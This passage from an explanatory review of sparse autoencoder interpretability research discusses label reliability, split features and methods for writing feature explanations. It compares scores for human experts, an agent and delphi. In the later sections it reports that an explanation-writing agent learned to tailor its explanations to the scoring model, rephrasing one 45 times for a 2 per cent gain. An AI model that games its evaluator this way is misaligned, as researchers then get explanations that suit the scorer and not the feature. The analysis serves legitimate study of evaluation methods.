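According to these labels, 84 to 90 per cent of the failures came from the SAE. The paper concludes that retraining the SAE would address them and that changing the explainer's prompt would not.

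The labels are too unreliable for that. One of the researchers behind the tool, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, made a reference set of 233 features. On this set, the experts' manual labels had a macro-F1 (the average F1 over the five categories) of 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's labels only 0.23 to 0.29. The set is weighted towards hard cases, because the tool sends experts the features that are most ambiguous to the classifier. But nearly all the counts in the table come from the classifier.

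In the manual labels, excluding split pairs, the experts blamed the feature 61 times and the explanation 20 times. That is a ratio of about three to one, but the tool had chosen the sample.

The label "noisy activation" also means only that an expert found no pattern in 20 examples. Three quarters of those examples came from below the top quarter of the activation range, where patterns are often harder to see. A feature with a clear effect on the model's output but no obvious pattern in its activating texts would look noisy too. The researchers acknowledge that such features may need their own category.

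The disagreement with *FADE* may be partly about standards. An expert who reads the explanation "belt" next to several examples of "under his belt" may accept it, while the clarity test requires a model to write suitable texts without seeing the examples. That test is much harder to pass, so more failures will appear to come from bad explanations.

The split features show why looking at one feature at a time isn't enough. One feature activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another on "state". Each had a faithful explanation, but an expert had to compare the two features to notice that the first seemed to cover every such word except "state".

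Automatic scores were a poor guide to incoherent features, and the experts hardly used them. A rule based only on fixed cut-offs for the scores and feature similarity labelled 58 per cent of the noisy features in the reference set as well-explained. The score cut-off was lenient, at an average of 0.35 where chance is 0.5, so a stricter one would presumably have caught more noisy features.

### Trying to write better explanations

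If the explanations are at fault, a better method should raise the scores. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) address two common faults in explanations, being too broad and ignoring a feature's unrelated meanings. They test each explanation on hard negatives chosen by similarity. They also write explanations in separate components, so that one feature can have several, and revise them step by step in a branching search. They report that both changes to the explanations improved quality, and that the harder negatives exposed biases in existing methods.

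*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a feature's output direction into a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe the feature, without using any activating texts. The trained model can explain features it was not trained on, including features from other SAEs.

Another approach is to have an agent investigate each feature, as Han, Xu and colleagues do in *SAGE*. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked delphi's explanations of 50 features from a Gemma 2 2B SAE by hand and rejected 19. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described inputs when the feature was about the output, two were wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One of the long ones used 89 words for what they summarised as "temporal information in formal event announcements".

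They then built an agent that could write test sentences, change the feature's activation and revise its explanation. It cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. They also asked interpretability researchers to write explanations with similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored all the explanations for 27 features:

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
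| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The 58 per cent for the experts in the post's summary is for detection alone, while the 84 per cent for delphi is the average of all three tests.

### Good explanations, or explanations the scorer likes

Parkhamchuk and Payne see the results as weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores, since no method can explain a feature well if it has no clean pattern. The best score for each feature averaged 91.6 per cent when at least half of the feature's activation fell on one token, and 76.7 per cent when no token accounted for a tenth of it. Each group has only five features, and the lower scores could also mean that patterns spread over many words are harder to describe, or harder for a scorer to apply.

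A ceiling can't explain why the experts scored much lower than delphi on the same features. For a feature that responds to "so far", delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent on detection. The expert's explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59 per cent.

The feature can't be at fault for the low score, and the expert's explanation is hard to blame. Judging by Delphi's score, nearly all the activating texts contained "so far", which the expert's explanation also covers. That explanation could be wrong only on non-activating texts with "thus far" or "to date", which should be rare. If the test had equal numbers of both kinds of text and Haiku made no mistakes on the non-activating ones, a score of 59 per cent means that it rejected about 80 per cent of the activating ones. Haiku must have misapplied the explanation, perhaps because it was long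 and described individual tokens.

Another expert explanation is that a feature "anticipates the next token being related to applications". It scored 55 per cent on detection, against 85.5 per cent for delphi's description of the inputs. The expert explanation may have scored low because it describes the feature's output, while detection tests how well an explanation predicts which inputs activate the feature, rather than because the scorer made avoidable mistakes. An agent like DAFI, which writes and tests separate explanations for inputs and outputs, would not have to choose between them.

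A third explanation, about grammatical words in non-standard uses, scored 30.5 per cent on detection and 26.5 per cent on fuzzing, though Parkhamchuk and Payne found it accurate when they tested it by hand. Haiku did far worse than chance with this explanation, so either the explanation or Haiku's interpretation of it was seriously wrong.

The experts almost matched delphi on the embedding score, which only measures closeness of meaning. They lost to it on the two tests in which Haiku had to apply the explanation as a rule. In EleutherAI's earlier comparison, human explanations did about as well as model-written ones on these tests, so people can write explanations that score well. The experts here had different instructions, which were to cover edge cases and mention effects on the output.

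The agent, by contrast, could see its scores and learned to tailor its explanations to the scorer. It rarely used its tool for changing the feature's activation, because the results didn't improve its detection or fuzzing scores. It rephrased one feature's explanation 45 times to gain 2 per cent. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its explanations became more like delphi's. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the explanation with the highest score beat both delphi and the agent. Some of that gain would appear even if all the explanations were equally good, because chance tends to inflate the highest of several noisy scores.

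Puri and colleagues found a similar effect in an explainer that other researchers had trained on explanations with high simulation scores. Its explanations scored slightly higher on clarity than Puri and colleagues' own, but much lower on responsiveness and purity.

All this suggests that delphi leads the experts mostly because its explanations suit the scorer by being short, about the input, and easy to apply. It doesn't prove that the experts' explanations were better, because Parkhamchuk and Payne judged them by their own criteria and no independent reader compared the two sets. Haiku, the scorer, also wrote the agent's and delphi's explanations, which may have been easier for it to apply than human ones.

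Two further tests on the same 27 features would help identify the cause of low scores. If people could find intruders among a low-scoring feature's activating texts, the feature itself would probably not be the cause. If people could then sort new texts better with the experts' explanations than with delphi's, the problem would be the scorer.
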